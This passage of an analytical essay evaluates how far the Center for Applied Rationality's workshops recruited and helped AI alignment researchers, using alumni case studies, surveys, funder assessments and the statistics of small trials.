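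| Krakovna | Came to take AI risk seriously and met her cofounders | Changed her doctoral project | – |

All six report some form of recruitment. So do the other seven alumni, if recruitment includes moving into effective altruism or other work on existential risk. Often the workshop only brought forward a change that would have happened anyway. Stefan Schubert, a researcher at the Centre for Effective Altruism, thought he might have followed much the same path one or two years later without it.

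Three of the six say the training made them better at research. Soares, most of whose staff had attended a CFAR workshop, estimated that 5–10% of MIRI's total research output was due to the personal effectiveness they gained from CFAR. He gave the example of double crux, which he thought had helped researchers work together. CFAR did not publish any calculation behind the figure.

Taylor's estimate was higher. If she was 15–20% more productive, then 13–17% of what she produced was due to CFAR. The two estimates could both be right if her colleagues gained less than she did. Taylor also counted what she gained from alumni events and the alumni network, not just the classes.

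Even on Soares's figures, recruitment was the larger benefit. MIRI had six research fellows. If they were equally productive, one fellow who would not otherwise have been there contributed 17% of their output, compared with Soares's 5–10%.

There is the least evidence that the training helped researchers choose better problems. Taylor changed jobs. In the fourth year of her doctorate, Krakovna moved to a project and an adviser that suited her better, and she thought the strategic thinking she had practised at CFAR and in the wider community made her more willing to switch. The switch helped her finish at least a year sooner, and she needed the doctorate to get the job at DeepMind. But she was not dropping an alignment project for a better one, and none of the other five describes doing so either. Benson-Tilsen comes closest. He thought that seeing the big picture had been essential to his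 work on AI safety, but he names no problem that he took up or abandoned as a result.

Of the other seven, Ben Hoffman, who wrote about effective altruism and existential risk, described an effect closer to what Salamon wanted. He became more comfortable building his own picture of a subject instead of following official decision rules, and began seeking out people who could inform him or test his ideas. This led him to notice how few people were doing interesting work on existential risk. He then spent several months studying the state of AI in detail.

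### Techniques or company?

In all but one of the thirteen accounts, Benson-Tilsen's, a conversation or a contact made through CFAR helped bring about the change of career. Peter McIntyre's account is typical. He was a medical student in Australia when he attended a workshop in January 2015 and met some organisers of an effective altruism conference. He went on to run its Melbourne edition, where conversations persuaded him to take time off from medical school. People he met through the conference then offered him jobs, including one at 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, where he became director of coaching.

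Only Fallenstein, Taylor and LaVictoire connect a named technique with a career decision. All three mention goal factoring, but other people were also involved. Fallenstein did her goal factoring in a conversation with CFAR staff, and Taylor discussed her decision with participants and staff. LaVictoire's techniques led him to Silicon Valley, and his friends later drew him to MIRI.

People mention techniques much more often when they describe their daily work. Taylor mentions double crux and Focusing, and Benson-Tilsen credits four techniques, including double crux and trigger-action plans, with improving his research. In these accounts, researchers joined the field mostly because of the people around them, though techniques did much to prepare them for the work.

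We can't tell from these accounts whether the techniques or the company drew people in, since nobody in them received the techniques without the company. A good dinner with the same guests might have recruited just as many people. But the workshops may deserve more credit than that, because starting with a list of bugs gives strangers a reason to spend an evening on why one of them can't leave her doctorate, which they don't usually do at a dinner. Garrabrant and Benson-Tilsen's summer programme also taught AI safety as well as rationality, and any part of it could have influenced them.

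### Working LaVictoire's numbers

LaVictoire's two percentages allow a rough calculation of how much credit CFAR deserves for his joining MIRI. Imagine a hundred people in his position in 2012. By his figures, 30 of them would end up at MIRI in a world without CFAR, and 60 in a world with it. If CFAR only ever raised a person's chance of joining, the 60 include all of the original 30, and the other 30 are there because of CFAR:

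$$\frac{0.60-0.30}{0.60} = 0.5$$

Since he did join, there is a 50% chance that he did so because of CFAR. The chance would be higher if CFAR sometimes deterred people from joining, because fewer than 30 of the 60 would then have joined without it. CFAR could easily have had that effect, since a workshop that helps a mathematician move to Silicon Valley may also lead him to stay there.

The result depends heavily on the 30%, which is the number LaVictoire was least able to know. CFAR's share would have been a quarter if he had said 45% and three quarters if he had said 15%. He warned that he did not expect to be especially well calibrated on such questions. It is hard to see how anyone could be, since nobody gets feedback on guesses about a world without CFAR.

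Taylor's figure of 10–50% is already an estimate of the same quantity, so CFAR's combined share for the two of them is between 0.6 and 1.0 of a researcher.

There are other reasons to be wary of such figures. People find it harder to set politeness aside when their answers will be published under their names. The alumni also knew how things had turned out, and it's easy to see a workshop as a turning point when a career change followed it. CFAR also chose from a larger pool of success stories, since it had compiled another 22 alumni profiles that it did not publish.

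Researchers' answers may also depend on who is asking. In *Victoria Krakovna*, a short question-and-answer profile from the Future of Life Institute, Krakovna explains how she got into the field. She credits the rationality community and the institute's events, and does not mention CFAR. This is compatible with what she told CFAR, since a workshop introduced her to the Boston community.

Hoffman said CFAR's influence was hard to separate from that of the surrounding community, and called the two together the "CFARbundle". He credited CFAR directly with about 20% of the changes in his thinking, and the community, which CFAR had some influence on, with another 40%. Stephanie Zolayvar, who left Google to join the startup Arbital and work on its discussion website, credited CFAR's programmes with a third of her progress towards being able to do important work, and the Bay Area community with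 the other two thirds. Most of the others did not try to divide the credit.

Adding up the stories would also count some benefits twice. CFAR gets credit for the Puerto Rico conference once through the institute's founders and again through Fallenstein, because she brought in Soares, who worked on MIRI's preparations for it.

Unnamed (2017), a user of the rationality forum LessWrong, posted a link there to the case studies. The only reader who commented reported updating "very slightly" towards the view that CFAR had a large impact. That seems about the right size of update to make from the numbers.

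### Getting unstuck

Two accounts are more specific and deserve more weight than the percentages. When Taylor got stuck on a research question, she used Focusing. She would ask herself, for instance, why she believed the thing could be done at all, and then examine whatever ideas and hunches the question brought to mind. This often helped her make progress again. Garrabrant used internal double crux, in which a person looks for the crux of a disagreement between two of their own views, and found a new way to think about a question he was working on.

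Two people describe using workshop exercises on research itself. Focusing would plausibly help too. A mathematician may believe a conjecture for reasons she has never put into words. Once she does, she may see that she was relying on an analogy with an easier problem, and that the analogy fails at the step where she is stuck.

The benefit probably does carry over to research, at least for some people, but it is hard to say how much it is worth. CFAR does not identify either research question, so nobody can look up what came of the new approach. Nobody recorded how long the researchers had been stuck, or how often they tried the technique and stayed stuck. Mathematicians also sometimes get unstuck in other ways, such as by going for a walk.

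### After 2017

Six months after CFAR described MIRI, the institute's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced that Taylor and LaVictoire had left and that MIRI's research priorities had shifted somewhat. Each had spent about two years there, so CFAR's share of their time at MIRI is one to two years of one researcher's work, plus any delay it saved. Taylor later wrote critically about her time at and around MIRI.

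Benson-Tilsen, by contrast, left alignment research. According to the Foresight Institute's *Tsvi Benson-Tilsen*, he took leave from his doctorate and joined MIRI full-time in June 2017, having already collaborated on logical induction. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* reports that after seven years he concluded that neither he nor anyone else was smart enough to work out how to make AI safe. The summer programme had taught him not to wait until he was better qualified. He now works on raising human intelligence, and in his profile on the funding website Manifund, *Tsvi Benson-Tilsen*, he lists AI alignment as his former occupation.

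By 2024, MIRI's leaders had largely lost hope in the research that CFAR had helped to staff. In the *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), they wrote that they had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and had made public communication and policy their top priority. MIRI (2024) announced in June that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave to work independently. Soares and MIRI's cofounder Eliezer Yudkowsky had set up and backed that team, but as AI advanced they came to doubt that its kind of work would produce significant results soon enough.

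In 2017 Soares credited CFAR with 5–10% of MIRI's research output, but seven years later he doubted that much of that research would pay off in time. His doubt doesn't make logical induction worse mathematics, and hardly anyone in 2015 foresaw how fast AI would advance. But getting Garrabrant to MIRI half a year sooner is only as valuable for AI safety as the work he did there, and the same goes for any gain in his colleagues' productivity.

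Soares remained executive director until 2023, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, and is now MIRI's president. Of the five researchers in the case studies, only Fallenstein is still on the staff list on MIRI's *Team* page. The page also lists Anna Salamon as a board member, which reflects how close the two organisations have been.

Krakovna is still at Google DeepMind. On her page on the website of MATS, a mentoring programme for new alignment researchers, she says she is testing how inclined AI models are to scheme, partly with "honeypots", situations that give a model an opportunity to misbehave. She also sits on the board of the Future of Life Institute and signed its 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. She has since written that the letter looks "a bit premature".

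Of the six, she had the least prior interest in AI safety and has stayed in mainstream alignment research the longest, so her case is probably the best evidence that CFAR recruited people into the field. It is harder, even for her, to tell whether she chose the right problems. She wrote in her profile for the Future of Life Institute that many of her assumptions were likely to be wrong because she was working on general AI before it existed, and that her work could turn out to be very important or "absolutely useless".

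## What do the alumni surveys show once selection is allowed for?

CFAR also tried to count how often its training changed people's paths, since thirteen hand-picked careers can't show that. In May 2016, it asked all its alumni whether CFAR had increased their positive impact on the world and, if so, what they were doing differently and how CFAR had contributed. It repeated the survey in June 2017 with more questions that called for written answers.

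CFAR's staff read each person's answers and judged whether the current path was high-impact, whether it was substantially better than the old one, and whether CFAR had played a significant role in the change. They counted anyone who met all three criteria as having an "increase in expected impact", or IEI. The impact could lie in the future if the person was taking concrete steps towards it. For example, the imaginary doctoral student would have an IEI if she had left her programme, was studying machine learning full-time, and wrote that a workshop got her to do it, even if nobody had hired her yet. Donors had to have given at least $5,000 to effective charities (or plan to give 5% of their income), and at least $5,000 more than they would have given without CFAR.

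By June 2017, CFAR had 894 alumni and had found an IEI in 159 (18%) of them. It sorted them by main type of work.

| Main type of work | People |
|---|---|
| Donating to effective altruist organisations or causes | 32 |
| Taking steps towards technical AI safety, with no job or track record in it yet | 28 |
| Other work in line with effective altruism, or preparing for it | 27 |
| Working at effective altruist or AI organisations other than MIRI and CFAR | 19 |
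| Leading local groups or events | 17 |
| Working at MIRI or collaborating with it | 15 |
| Working for CFAR or for SPARC and ESPR, two rationality summer camps for teenagers | 13 |
| Other | 8 |

Even if everyone in the MIRI row and the row for other organisations had done alignment research, that would be only 34 people, or 4% of alumni. The true number is lower, because the row for other organisations includes people at places such as GiveWell, which evaluates charities. The 28 people preparing for technical work had not yet produced any. The categories also don't show how well people do their work, so the count is mostly evidence about recruitment.

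Roughly half the alumni never filled in the survey. The 18% is calculated as if nearly all of them were unaffected, so it may understate how many people credited CFAR with a change. Among the 450 or so who answered, the rate was about 36%, but people who feel that a workshop changed their lives are presumably more willing to answer questions about it. CFAR also recorded about a quarter of respondents as having no IEI because they had written too little to judge. CFAR's own staff made these judgements, deciding from a few written sentences whether CFAR had mattered.

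### Who changed course

Among alumni who had belonged to the effective altruism or rationality communities before they attended, 32% had an IEI, compared with 14% of the others. This gap could exist because many of the first group were heading for such work anyway. It could also exist because the training helped them more, since someone who already has a cause may have more use for a class on career decisions.

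These figures can average 18% only if about a fifth of alumni, or some 190 people, were already involved in one of the communities. Those people would account for about 60 of the IEIs, leaving about 100 among alumni with no recorded tie to either community. That is some good news for CFAR, because these alumni probably had fewer other routes into this kind of work. CFAR did not report how many of them went into AI safety and how many were donors.

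People with an IEI were also more likely to have volunteered for CFAR or attended an alumni workshop since April 2015 (35%, compared with 7% of other respondents) and to say they had moved to the Bay Area because of CFAR (29%, compared with 7%). Unlike earlier involvement, these things happened after people met CFAR, so they may be effects of the training. But they may also reflect enthusiasm that people already had, and people who credit CFAR with their move are probably more willing to credit it with their career too.

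### A workshop that does nothing

A hypothetical example shows how much selection alone can affect the results. Suppose that 30% of people already committed to AI safety enter the field within a few years, whether or not they attend a workshop, and that 5% of other people do. Suppose also that 80 of the 100 people at a workshop are already committed, compared with 20 of the 100 people in a comparison group who did not attend.

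| Group | Committed people who enter the field | Others who enter the field | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 workshop participants | 30% of 80 = 24 | 5% of 20 = 1 | 25 |
| 100 people in the comparison group | 30% of 20 = 6 | 5% of 80 = 4 | 10 |

Participants enter the field at two and a half times the rate of the comparison group, although the workshop had no effect. Comparing only the committed people in each group would show this, because 30% of them enter the field in both. In practice, commitment is hard to record. A question about whether someone has heard of AI risk will group a person who once read a blog post with one who has written a paper with MIRI, and the workshop may attract more people like the second.

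CFAR had no comparison group. It relied on its third criterion, which should exclude people who would have made the same change anyway. In the example, all 25 participants who entered the field would have done so without the workshop. If they knew this, they would all say that the workshop made no difference, and the number of IEIs would be zero. But they may not know it, because they talked about their careers at the workshop and later changed jobs. If half of them sincerely credit the workshop, its organisers will report an IEI rate of about 12%, even though the workshop changed nobody's path.

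A real effect would be just as hard to find. Suppose the workshop raises the committed participants' chance of entering the field from 30% to 36%. About 29 of them would then enter instead of 24, which would be an excellent result for a four-day workshop. But nobody, including the participants themselves, could reliably say which five of the 29 entered because of the workshop.

### Why the AI-focused programmes came out ahead

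CFAR also rated the size of each IEI from 0.1 to 10. Its staff found that this helped only a little, because people's impact seemed to differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Without an upper limit, they could not have said whether the founder of a successful nonprofit deserved a 10, an 80 or a 200, and the choice would have greatly changed the total.

By these ratings, the increase in impact was about 3.3 times as large for people at AI-focused programmes as for people at mainline workshops. The AI-focused programmes were the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, the course for machine learning researchers, and a Workshop on AI Safety Strategy. CFAR averaged two estimates to get the 3.3 figure, because many people had attended several programmes and it could not tell which of them had increased their impact.

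If someone with a rating of 8 attended a mainline workshop and then the summer programme, the first analysis credited each programme with the full 8. On this basis, the AI-focused programmes came out 3.7 times as high. The second analysis credited only the first programme a person attended, so the mainline workshop got the 8 and the summer programme got nothing. The ratio fell to 2.9. The first analysis favours programmes that attract enthusiastic returners, and the second ignores everything that happened after a person's first visit.

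Selection alone could produce a ratio of this size. With the percentages from the invented example, an AI-focused programme attended only by committed people would see 30% of them enter the field. If 16% of the people at a mainline workshop were committed, 9% of its participants would enter:

$$0.16 \times 30\% + 0.84 \times 5\% \approx 9\%, \qquad \frac{30\%}{9\%} \approx 3.3$$

Neither programme has had any effect. It is also plausible to assume that everyone at the AI-focused programme is committed, since the summer programme was meant for people who already wanted to make technical progress on alignment.

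The rating scale may have widened the gap. CFAR's staff gave their highest average ratings to people who worked with MIRI or with effective altruist and AI organisations, so a programme that supplied staff to MIRI was likely to score well. The first summer programme also lasted 20 days, five times as long as a mainline workshop, so it could have had over three times the effect on each person but less effect per day.

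But some of the 3.3 may well be a real effect. Doing research alongside MIRI's staff for several days is a good way for a mathematician to find out whether to apply for a job there, and mainline workshops didn't offer that.

### Interviews with the most successful alumni

CFAR knew that a survey could not establish what would have happened without CFAR's influence. In July 2017 it asked 29 of its highest-impact alumni for 20-minute interviews. It chose people whose work was relevant to existential risk and whom it had plausibly influenced, and left out anyone whose impact came mainly from working at CFAR. Two did not reply or did not want a profile, and CFAR excluded five more because it seemed to have had little effect on their paths. It wrote two-page profiles of the remaining 22 and had them check the facts.

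CFAR deserves credit for excluding those five, since it could have kept them as success stories. The exclusions also suggest how much the survey may overstate CFAR's influence. CFAR had thought its influence plausible in all 29 cases, but a closer look at 27 of them ruled out nearly one in five. If the same share of the 159 IEIs were ruled out, about 130 would be left. That is only a rough guide, because the people in the 29 cases were not typical alumni and CFAR did not report whether the five had been among the 159.

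Besides asking what "counterfactual you" would be doing, the interviewers asked what else had shaped each person's path, to avoid overstating CFAR's part. They also asked for specifics, such as which conversation had mattered or what someone had used a technique for. The staff then estimated how likely each person was to have been doing roughly the same thing without CFAR, and what share of the responsibility, from 0% to 100%, CFAR deserved. They concluded that 13 of the 22 had an increase in impact worth at least as much as a new hire at an effective altruist organisation.

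Outsiders cannot check this, because CFAR kept the profiles private and did not publish the shares. Many of the judgements were also forecasts, because CFAR had included 12 of the 22 mainly for work it expected them to do later.

The facts CFAR did publish point strongly to selection. Twelve of the 22 worked directly on AI safety, nine of them on technical research. All twelve knew about AI safety before they came to CFAR. It was already a major focus for eight of them, some of whom had done research with MIRI. CFAR had also recognised most of the 22 as especially promising when they arrived.

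Even so, CFAR may have made a difference to them. The doctoral student arguably has AI safety as a major focus too, and she still can't send her email. But these findings narrow the claim that the training recruits people, since CFAR seems rarely to have turned people new to the subject into alignment researchers. It may more often have helped people who already cared about AI safety to act, or to act sooner.

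The interviews also gave a little evidence for the other two claims. Some alumni said they found it easier to think separately about how AI was likely to develop, the social pressures around discussing its risks, and their own motives. That is close to what Salamon wanted, and it might help someone choose better problems to work on. Others said a technique they used regularly helped them prioritise tasks or understand computer programs more deeply. CFAR did not report how many people said each thing, or check whether their judgement had improved.

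CFAR drew lessons from these findings about what sorts of participants to seek out. The findings are more useful for that than for measuring the training's effect. If the people who go on to do important work are mostly those who already looked promising and cared about AI, CFAR has good reason to invite more of them. But it would see the same pattern even if its classes taught them nothing.

### What funders found

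Funders can also start with people who already do valuable work and ask how they got there. CFAR took this approach when it applied to the Long-Term Future Fund (2019), which makes grants for work on existential risk. It said that 27% of those at a 2019 conference on beneficial AI in Puerto Rico had attended one of its workshops. It also listed 24 people who had decided to work on AI safety after one of its programmes, with confidential estimates of its own part in each decision. Sixteen of the 24 were at MIRI, three on OpenAI's safety team, two at a Berkeley research centre, and one each at three other organisations.

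The 27% figure shows that workshops were popular among people in the field, but not that they brought anyone into it. Some people may have attended a workshop after they started working on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute also held the conference, and several of its founders were CFAR alumni, so the guests probably belonged to the same social circles as CFAR alumni.

Oliver Habryka, who assessed the application, recommended $150,000, which a private donor then provided instead. He found CFAR hard to evaluate from outside and relied largely on his trust in its staff, partly because he had made some of his own best decisions at its events. In the same round of grants, he looked at a productivity coach who had published about 60 testimonials, none of them critical. He decided not to give them much weight, since an unbiased sample would have included some complaints. The same caution applies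 to CFAR's published case studies.

Open Philanthropy's demands on CFAR grew stricter over time. In *Center for Applied Rationality General Support*, the write-up of its 2016 grant, Open Philanthropy hoped to see alumni who gave CFAR some credit and were doing highly impactful work. CFAR could have met that standard through selection alone. In *Center for Applied Rationality* (2018), Open Philanthropy reported awarding another $1 million over two years and said it would judge CFAR mainly on whether it provided "adequate evidence" that its programmes had improved people's careers. Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality* (2020) lists the next grant for CFAR's general work as $375,000 in February 2020. Open Philanthropy called it an "exit grant" that would pay for about another year, and gave no reason for ending its support.

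That autumn, Open Philanthropy ran its own detailed survey. It invited 242 people whose careers it and its advisers considered especially valuable for the long-term future, and 217 replied. They worked or planned to work on AI risk, pandemic prevention, growing effective altruism and similar causes, so this was not a sample of alignment researchers. Open Philanthropy offered each of them $200 to complete the survey, which probably took about three hours.

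Respondents first chose up to four things from their lives since the age of 11 that had most increased their expected positive impact. They could choose anything, and some chose a parent or medical school. Fewer than 16 people, or under 8%, named CFAR. But the answers were so varied that this put CFAR fourth among all the organisations, writings, forums and individuals named, as Open Philanthropy reports.

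They then saw a list of 34 influences, including CFAR, and rated how much each had helped or hindered them. Open Philanthropy gave an influence 10 points if it had helped someone a lot, 3 if it had helped, and 1 if it had helped slightly, and subtracted points on the same scale for harm. Finally, respondents picked the three influences that had helped them most. Open Philanthropy also calculated results that gave more weight to people whose careers it valued more highly.

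CFAR did well on some of these measures and much less well on others. In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Rose placed it in a "second tier" with OpenAI and LessWrong. The first tier included 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university groups, and the writings of Yudkowsky and the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Peter Singer.

The answers depended partly on how Open Philanthropy asked. In a sample of 50 respondents, about 20% chose something from the list over an influence they had earlier named unprompted. Open Philanthropy came first or second when it was on the list, but 13th or 15th when respondents had to name influences themselves. It could see who gave each answer, and it was a possible funder for many of them. CFAR's fourth place among the unprompted answers is therefore the most persuasive result in its favor, though it rests on a handful of people.

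Selection affects this survey even more than CFAR's own. As Rose acknowledges, it is mostly about success stories. Perhaps fifteen successful people named CFAR, but nobody asked the many alumni who attended the same workshops and went on working as before. Some of the advisers who suggested respondents worked at organisations on the list, and CFAR's leaders were among those who commented on the design. When respondents first listed influences, Open Philanthropy told them not to worry yet about whether something else would have had a similar effect. It asked about that later, but its rankings are based on how often people named an influence, not on how much they would have lost without it.

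Three years later, in 2023, CFAR had almost disappeared from the answers to a similar survey. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by Asya, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), reports the results from 329 people. Asked without prompting for their top four influences, 25% named a university group, 20% 80,000 Hours, 12% effective altruism conferences and 11% Yudkowsky's writing. Seven people named ESPR, the summer camp. CFAR is not in the published table, where the least common entries have five mentions.

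The 2023 survey is weak evidence about what CFAR did in its busiest years. CFAR's workshops with MIRI had ended in early 2020, and many people in the survey were probably too new to have attended one. The survey does show that the field could recruit without these workshops. It is less clear that the field could have done so in 2014, because several of the programmes that people named in 2023 did not exist then.

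### One researcher, several programmes

The people whose careers Asya describes usually passed through several programmes. Gabe, for example, received a copy of *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk, when he started at Harvard. He joined a weekly discussion, went to a long workshop in California, attended a research bootcamp, and did an internship at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. He later ran Harvard's AI safety group, worked with another research organisation, and joined OpenAI. At least four groups could count him as a success, and each might be right that he would not be at OpenAI without them.

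Suppose a student becomes an alignment researcher after attending a reading group, a workshop and a mentoring programme. The usual way to measure the effect of any one of these is to ask what would have happened without it if everything else had stayed the same.

| What the student needed | Credit to the reading group | Credit to the workshop | Credit to the mentoring | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
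| All three programmes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 researchers |
| Any one of the three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 researchers |

Each entry is correct, but both totals are wrong because there is only one researcher. This matters to anyone funding all three programmes. If each programme spends $20,000 on her and she needed all three, each can report a new researcher for $20,000, though the total cost was $60,000. If any one would have been enough, each looks like a waste of money, but cancelling all three would lose her.

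One remedy from game theory, the Shapley value, averages what each of three programmes adds over every order in which a researcher might have encountered them. If she needed all three, only the last one changes the outcome, and if any one was enough, only the first does. Each programme comes first in a third of the possible orders and last in a third, so in both cases each gets a third of the credit for her, and the shares add up to one. But using this method for real people requires knowing what they would have done with every combination of programmes, which is even harder to guess than what they would have done without one of them.

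Funders have mostly used rules of thumb to divide credit. When respondents to the 2020 survey named a programme that MIRI and CFAR ran together, Open Philanthropy gave each organisation half the credit, as Salamon had recommended. Respondents to Rethink Priorities' broader *EA Survey 2020* could credit more than one influence, and the six most popular answers alone, from personal contacts (38.7%) to the 80,000 Hours podcast (20.6%), add up to 176%.

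CFAR's 159 IEIs have the same problem, since each alum counts as one whether CFAR deserves nearly all the credit or a modest part of it. If CFAR's average share were a third, the share Zolayvar gave it in her case study, the 159 IEIs would amount to 53 people's worth of change. The total also counts some of the impact twice. Thirteen of the 159 had gone to work for CFAR or the two summer camps, and much of the good they did there was through the people they taught. If one of them taught a mathematician who then joined MIRI, CFAR would have counted two increases in impact for one additional alignment researcher.

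## What did before-and-after and randomised studies of the workshops find?

Random admission would avoid most of these problems. CFAR tried it once, in the summer of 2012, when it still called its workshops minicamps. It admitted 15 applicants by lottery, kept another 17 as controls, and surveyed both groups before the workshops and about a year afterwards.

In a December 2013 fundraising appeal, CFAR reported that income, happiness and exercise had not visibly risen, and called this "non-negligible evidence of absence". One reader was pleased that CFAR had run a trial but thought it had announced the bad news and then ignored it, and asked whether any result could persuade CFAR to close. CFAR answered that it had never expected much from the trial. It said it had asked a few people many questions, knowing that most results would be negative, to find out which effects were worth testing properly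 later.

That is a sensible use of a pilot study, but a study too small to find an effect can't provide much evidence that the effect is absent.

### What 32 people could show

With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the smallest effect that a trial has an 80% chance of detecting is about

$$d \approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of the two groups. A difference has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant, and a further 0.84 gives a real effect a four-in-five chance of getting that far. With 15 and 17 people, $d$ is about 1.0. To produce an effect of that size, the workshop would have had to lift the average participant above 84% of the controls.

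| True effect (d) | Comparable to | Chance that the 2012 trial would detect it | People needed in each group for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | – | 81% | 16 |
| 0.65 | The average in the studies behind trigger-action plans | 45% | 38 |
| 0.45 | The largest gain in CFAR's 2015 study, described below | 25% | 78 |
| 0.2 | The gain in happiness in the 2015 study | 9% | 392 |

CFAR could have improved its chances of detecting an effect by comparing how much each person had changed instead of comparing final scores. Even then, it would probably have missed most effects of the size it found later.

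If the workshop raised happiness by 0.3 standard deviations, a trial with 15 participants and 17 controls would still fail to reach significance about 87% of the time, compared with 95% if the workshop had no effect. So if CFAR meant only that the differences were not significant, the result barely favours "no effect". If it meant that the participants ended up no happier than the controls, the result favours "no effect" by about 2.5 to 1, which is modest evidence. Without the figures for each group, readers can't tell which CFAR meant.

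CFAR found improvements on two brief measures, one of emotional stability and one of general self-efficacy (seeing problems as solvable and oneself as able to solve them). Keys, then CFAR's research associate, reports in *2015 Longitudinal Study* that both improvements were significant at the 1% level. He also warns that a small sample and many outcomes make false positives more likely and tend to inflate any effect that reaches significance.

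The inflation could be large. In a plain comparison of 15 people with 17, a difference must be about 0.9 standard deviations to be significant at the 1% level, so a smaller effect can reach that level only if the study overestimates it. When Keys later measured the same two traits in a larger group, the gains were 0.16 and 0.13. Whether chance could have produced both 2012 results depends on how many things CFAR measured. If the workshop had no effect on any of 20 independent measures, two or more would reach the 1% level less than 2% of the time. With 50 measures, the figure would be about 9%.

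### Results that stayed unpublished

In the 2013 appeal, CFAR said it would soon post details of the trial on its blog, including many more negative results. A year later, a critic pointed out that CFAR's website claimed to be breaking new ground with randomised trials, although CFAR had not published a paper on one. CFAR agreed it shouldn't be making that claim, said it was "a bit embarrassed" not to have written up the trial, and thought it would probably randomise admissions again in 2015.

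In December 2015, a member of the 2012 control group commented on the online version of Keys's report, complaining that CFAR had never reported the earlier trial's data and that this made them trust the new results less. CFAR replied that it had thought the trial too small to be informative, but that not writing it up had been a mistake, and again promised to release the numbers soon. It doesn't seem to have published them in full or run a second trial of admissions.

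Small trials are worth publishing because people can pool their results. One trial of this size can't reliably detect an effect much below 1.0, but ten pooled trials could detect an effect of 0.3. CFAR ran enough workshops to have completed ten trials within a few years, though it would have had to turn away a few good applicants each time.

In *Surprise as a Cue to Probability*, CFAR reported the first of a planned series of online experiments and promised to publish every result in the series, exciting or not. The experiment tested a technique that CFAR sometimes used against overconfident planning. Someone who feels sure of finishing a project by Thursday imagines reaching Thursday night with the project unfinished, and asks how surprised they would be. If they would not be very surprised, they should lower their estimate of the chance of finishing on time.

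CFAR randomly assigned the 101 subjects to three groups and asked them to estimate probabilities about Americans, such as the chance that a conservative aged 18 to 29 has a tattoo. The first group just gave estimates. Before estimating, the second group considered how surprised they would be to learn that such a person had a tattoo, and the third considered both that and how surprised they would be to learn that the person had none. Neither technique made people significantly more accurate. The second group, which imagined only that the outcome was true, gave higher estimates than the other groups on all 13 questions, and CFAR concluded that imagining an outcome may make it seem more likely.

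When planning, people imagine failure, so this bias might counteract their overconfidence, but that would offset one error with another rather than improve their judgement of the project. CFAR thought the technique might still work with more instruction, or on questions closer to planning. The study had about 34 people in each group, so it could also have missed a moderate benefit. Still, it was a randomised test of whether a CFAR technique improved people's judgement, which is more relevant to alignment research than how much they exercise.

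### A year after the workshop

For his 2015 study, Keys dropped random admission and compared participants with their earlier selves. Random admission would have meant finding people who wanted to attend and then keeping them away for a year, and he could study many more people without it. CFAR asked everyone who attended one of nine workshops between February 2014 and April 2015 to complete a survey about a week beforehand. Of the 196 people who did, 135 completed another about a year later. They were 27 on average.

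Keys measured each change in standard deviations of the scores before the workshop. A gain of 0.45 would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 67th percentile.

| Measure | Change (d) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | Yes |
| Emotions help more than they hinder | 0.41 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with work, school or career | 0.36 | Yes |
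| How often people find a new technique that works | 0.34 | Yes |
| Feeling less stuck in life | 0.31 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | Yes |
| Motivation while working | 0.24 | Yes |
| Efficiency while working | 0.21 | No |
| A reasoning puzzle | 0.19 | No |
| General self-efficacy | 0.16 | Yes |
| Emotional stability | 0.13 | Yes |
| Income | 0.05 | No |
| Useful conversations | 0.02 | No |
| Hours worked | −0.10 | No |

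His summary covers 24 measures, some of them not shown here, and 13 improved significantly. Chance alone would produce about one significant improvement, so something had changed for these people.

The largest gain was on four questions about how people carry out projects. Participants reported that they more often planned specific tasks, thought ahead about obstacles, and finished what they had started, all of which could help a researcher. The fourth habit, finding out how other people had fared with similar projects, did not increase significantly. Kahneman's curriculum team failed to do this until he asked their expert. Of the four habits, it might help a researcher most to avoid spending a year on an approach that others have already tried.

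After the workshop, participants rated the efficiency of their last working day at 69% of what they were capable of, up from 65% before it. This relative gain of about 6% is close to Soares's estimate that 5–10% of MIRI's output was due to what its staff had gained from CFAR. The agreement may be a coincidence, because the gain was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06), was based on participants' ratings of a single day, and came from people in many occupations.

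Keys's figures also help separate the effect of training from differences in who attends. In a 2013 survey of LessWrong readers, CFAR alumni reported finding a useful new technique every 81 days, compared with every 154 days for other readers. But the people in Keys's study already found one every 98 days before they attended, so the workshop probably didn't cause much of the gap in the reader survey. Afterwards they found one every 59 days. They heard about new techniques no more often than before, but they tried more of them, and a larger share worked (39%, up from 31%).

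Alumni's stronger growth mindset, the belief that people can change and improve, also seems to predate the workshops. In the reader survey, alumni scored higher on this than other readers did. But Keys's participants scored even higher than those alumni before they had attended a workshop, and the workshop did not change their scores.

### Did anyone think better?

In the 2013 appeal, CFAR said it wanted the community it was building to have competence, accurate beliefs (especially when data are scarce and wishful thinking is tempting), and a desire to do good. Keys's study was mainly about competence and well-being. He states that it did not focus on people's ability to form true beliefs or their impact on the world. Salamon's argument about alignment depends on both.

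He included questions on four kinds of reasoning error. Three sets tested calibration, anchoring (in which an irrelevant number pulls a person's estimate towards it), and whether people's preferences changed with the format of the question. To stop people from remembering the answers, he gave each question to half the participants before the workshop and to the other half afterwards. The participants as a whole showed no significant bias on these three kinds of error, so he could not test whether the workshop reduced it. They may have been unusually good at such questions, or the samples may have been too small to reveal their mistakes. Either way, the result doesn't count for or against the training.

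The fourth was a puzzle. Jack, who is married, is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George, who is not married. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. Many people answer that it is impossible to tell without knowing whether Anne is married. Researchers need the same habit of working through each case when they don't know which one they are in.

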